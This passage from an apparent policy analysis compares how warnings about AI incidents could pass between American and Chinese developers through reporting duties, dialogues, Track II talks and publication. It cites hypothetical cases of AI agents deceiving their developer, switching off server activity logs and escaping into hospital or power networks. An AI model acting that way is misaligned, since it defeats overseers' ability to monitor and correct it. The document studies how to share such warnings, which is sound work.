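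Smaller countries have also raised the subject at the United Nations. Costa Rica called for common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that countries' systems can exchange, all before the UN's next AI dialogue in 2027. In the same discussion, a speaker described an Estonian project to develop identities and registers for AI agents. In July, Hugging Face could not find out on its own whose agent was attacking it. A register that several countries recognised could help future victims do so.

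These efforts mainly connect governments. A developer benefits if its government takes part and tells it what other countries have reported. Most of the countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed lacked stable arrangements for reporting incidents, so governments would often have little to pass on yet.

### Institutions in China

China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented itself abroad in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a coalition that includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It can speak to foreign institutes, and its members have the technical staff, but it cannot require companies to report anything.

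The CAC has that power, at least for cybersecurity. *AI incident reporting* describes draft rules from December 2023 that would have required reports of the three most serious classes of cybersecurity incident within one hour. The final rules, which took effect on 1 November 2025, keep the one-hour deadline for operators of critical infrastructure and give most other network operators four hours. Both deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours.

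But these rules concern damage to networks and data, whatever caused it. They would probably apply if an agent stole a large database, but probably not if it learned to deceive its developer during training and broke nothing. The emergency plan that Elmgren and Koh mention prepares the authorities to respond to an AI disaster rather than to collect early signs of one.

Seventeen companies signed voluntary Chinese commitments in December 2024. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had signed a voluntary international set at a summit in Seoul that May, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Seoul signatories promised to work toward sharing information but did not create a channel for it.

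### Unofficial talks

Experts from different countries can meet even when their governments won't. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on a list of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

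The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held talks on AI and national security since 2019, and in 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. This kind of work could now help officials who are trying to define an "incident" in both languages.

Some unofficial talks include developers. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, so they would still have had to pass any warning on to a Chinese company. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a wider range of contributors, including staff from Alibaba, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI and Anthropic.

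People who have worked on such a document together know whom to contact later, but an employee who revealed an unpublished finding to a foreign competitor could lose her job or break the law. Track II talks can therefore build familiarity, develop common terms, and spread findings that are already public. They are poorly suited to sharing a company's confidential discoveries unless the company decides to use them for that.

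### When one country's developer sees it first

Suppose a Chinese developer finds during training that its agents have learned to switch off the activity logs on the servers they use. The agents have harmed nobody, and no American company has seen its own agents do this. The table shows what information would reach an American developer, and what would reach the Chinese developer if an American company had made the discovery instead.

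| Route | Discovery in China | Discovery in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report at home | Probably none, without damage | Possibly under the deception category in California, but the state would publish only annual aggregates |
| Industry sharing | No channel to the Frontier Model Forum is publicly known | Forum members could hear, but no Chinese company is one |
| US-China incident channel | Depends on an unpublished definition | The same |
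| US-China dialogue | Possible at the next round, if the developer tells Beijing | Possible at the next round, if the developer tells Washington |
| Unofficial talks | Only what the company lets its staff say | The same |
| Publication | Reaches everyone at once | Reaches everyone at once |

Publication is the only channel that reliably reaches a developer in the other country, and the other channels depend on someone's permission. The ROME paper is one example of publication. OpenAI's framework of September 2026 also relies on it, with a target of 12 business days for a minor investigation. If OpenAI met that target, a Chinese developer would hear about it roughly 16 calendar days after the investigation began, compared with up to 68 days if it had to wait for a dialogue that kept to the autumn's schedule. American export controls also generally don't apply to published information, whereas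 a company's lawyers might hesitate over a private message to a Chinese rival.

An American company could usually test a Chinese developer's finding more easily than a Chinese company could test an American one. Many Chinese developers release their weights, so an American company could download the model, reproduce the behaviour and test its own monitors against it. An American finding would usually concern a closed model, and Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its services since September 2025. A Chinese developer would have to work from the description alone, and a short one might not be enough to build a good test.

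A third country could sometimes relay warnings between the United States and China. The UK AI Security Institute tests American models before release, and Britain has held its own AI dialogue with China's foreign ministry. But if the institute told Beijing about an American company's unpublished finding without the company's consent, it might lose access to the company's next model. It could safely pass on only a general warning the developer had approved, such as advice to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

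Publication is much less suitable if the agents have left the developer's servers and entered a hospital network or a power company in the other country. A public post could show other attackers where to look, and the victim might not see it in time. The developer would have to tell its own government, which would need to know whom to call in the other capital and be confident of an answer. Between Washington and Beijing, that depends on the parts of the incident channel that neither government has yet made public.
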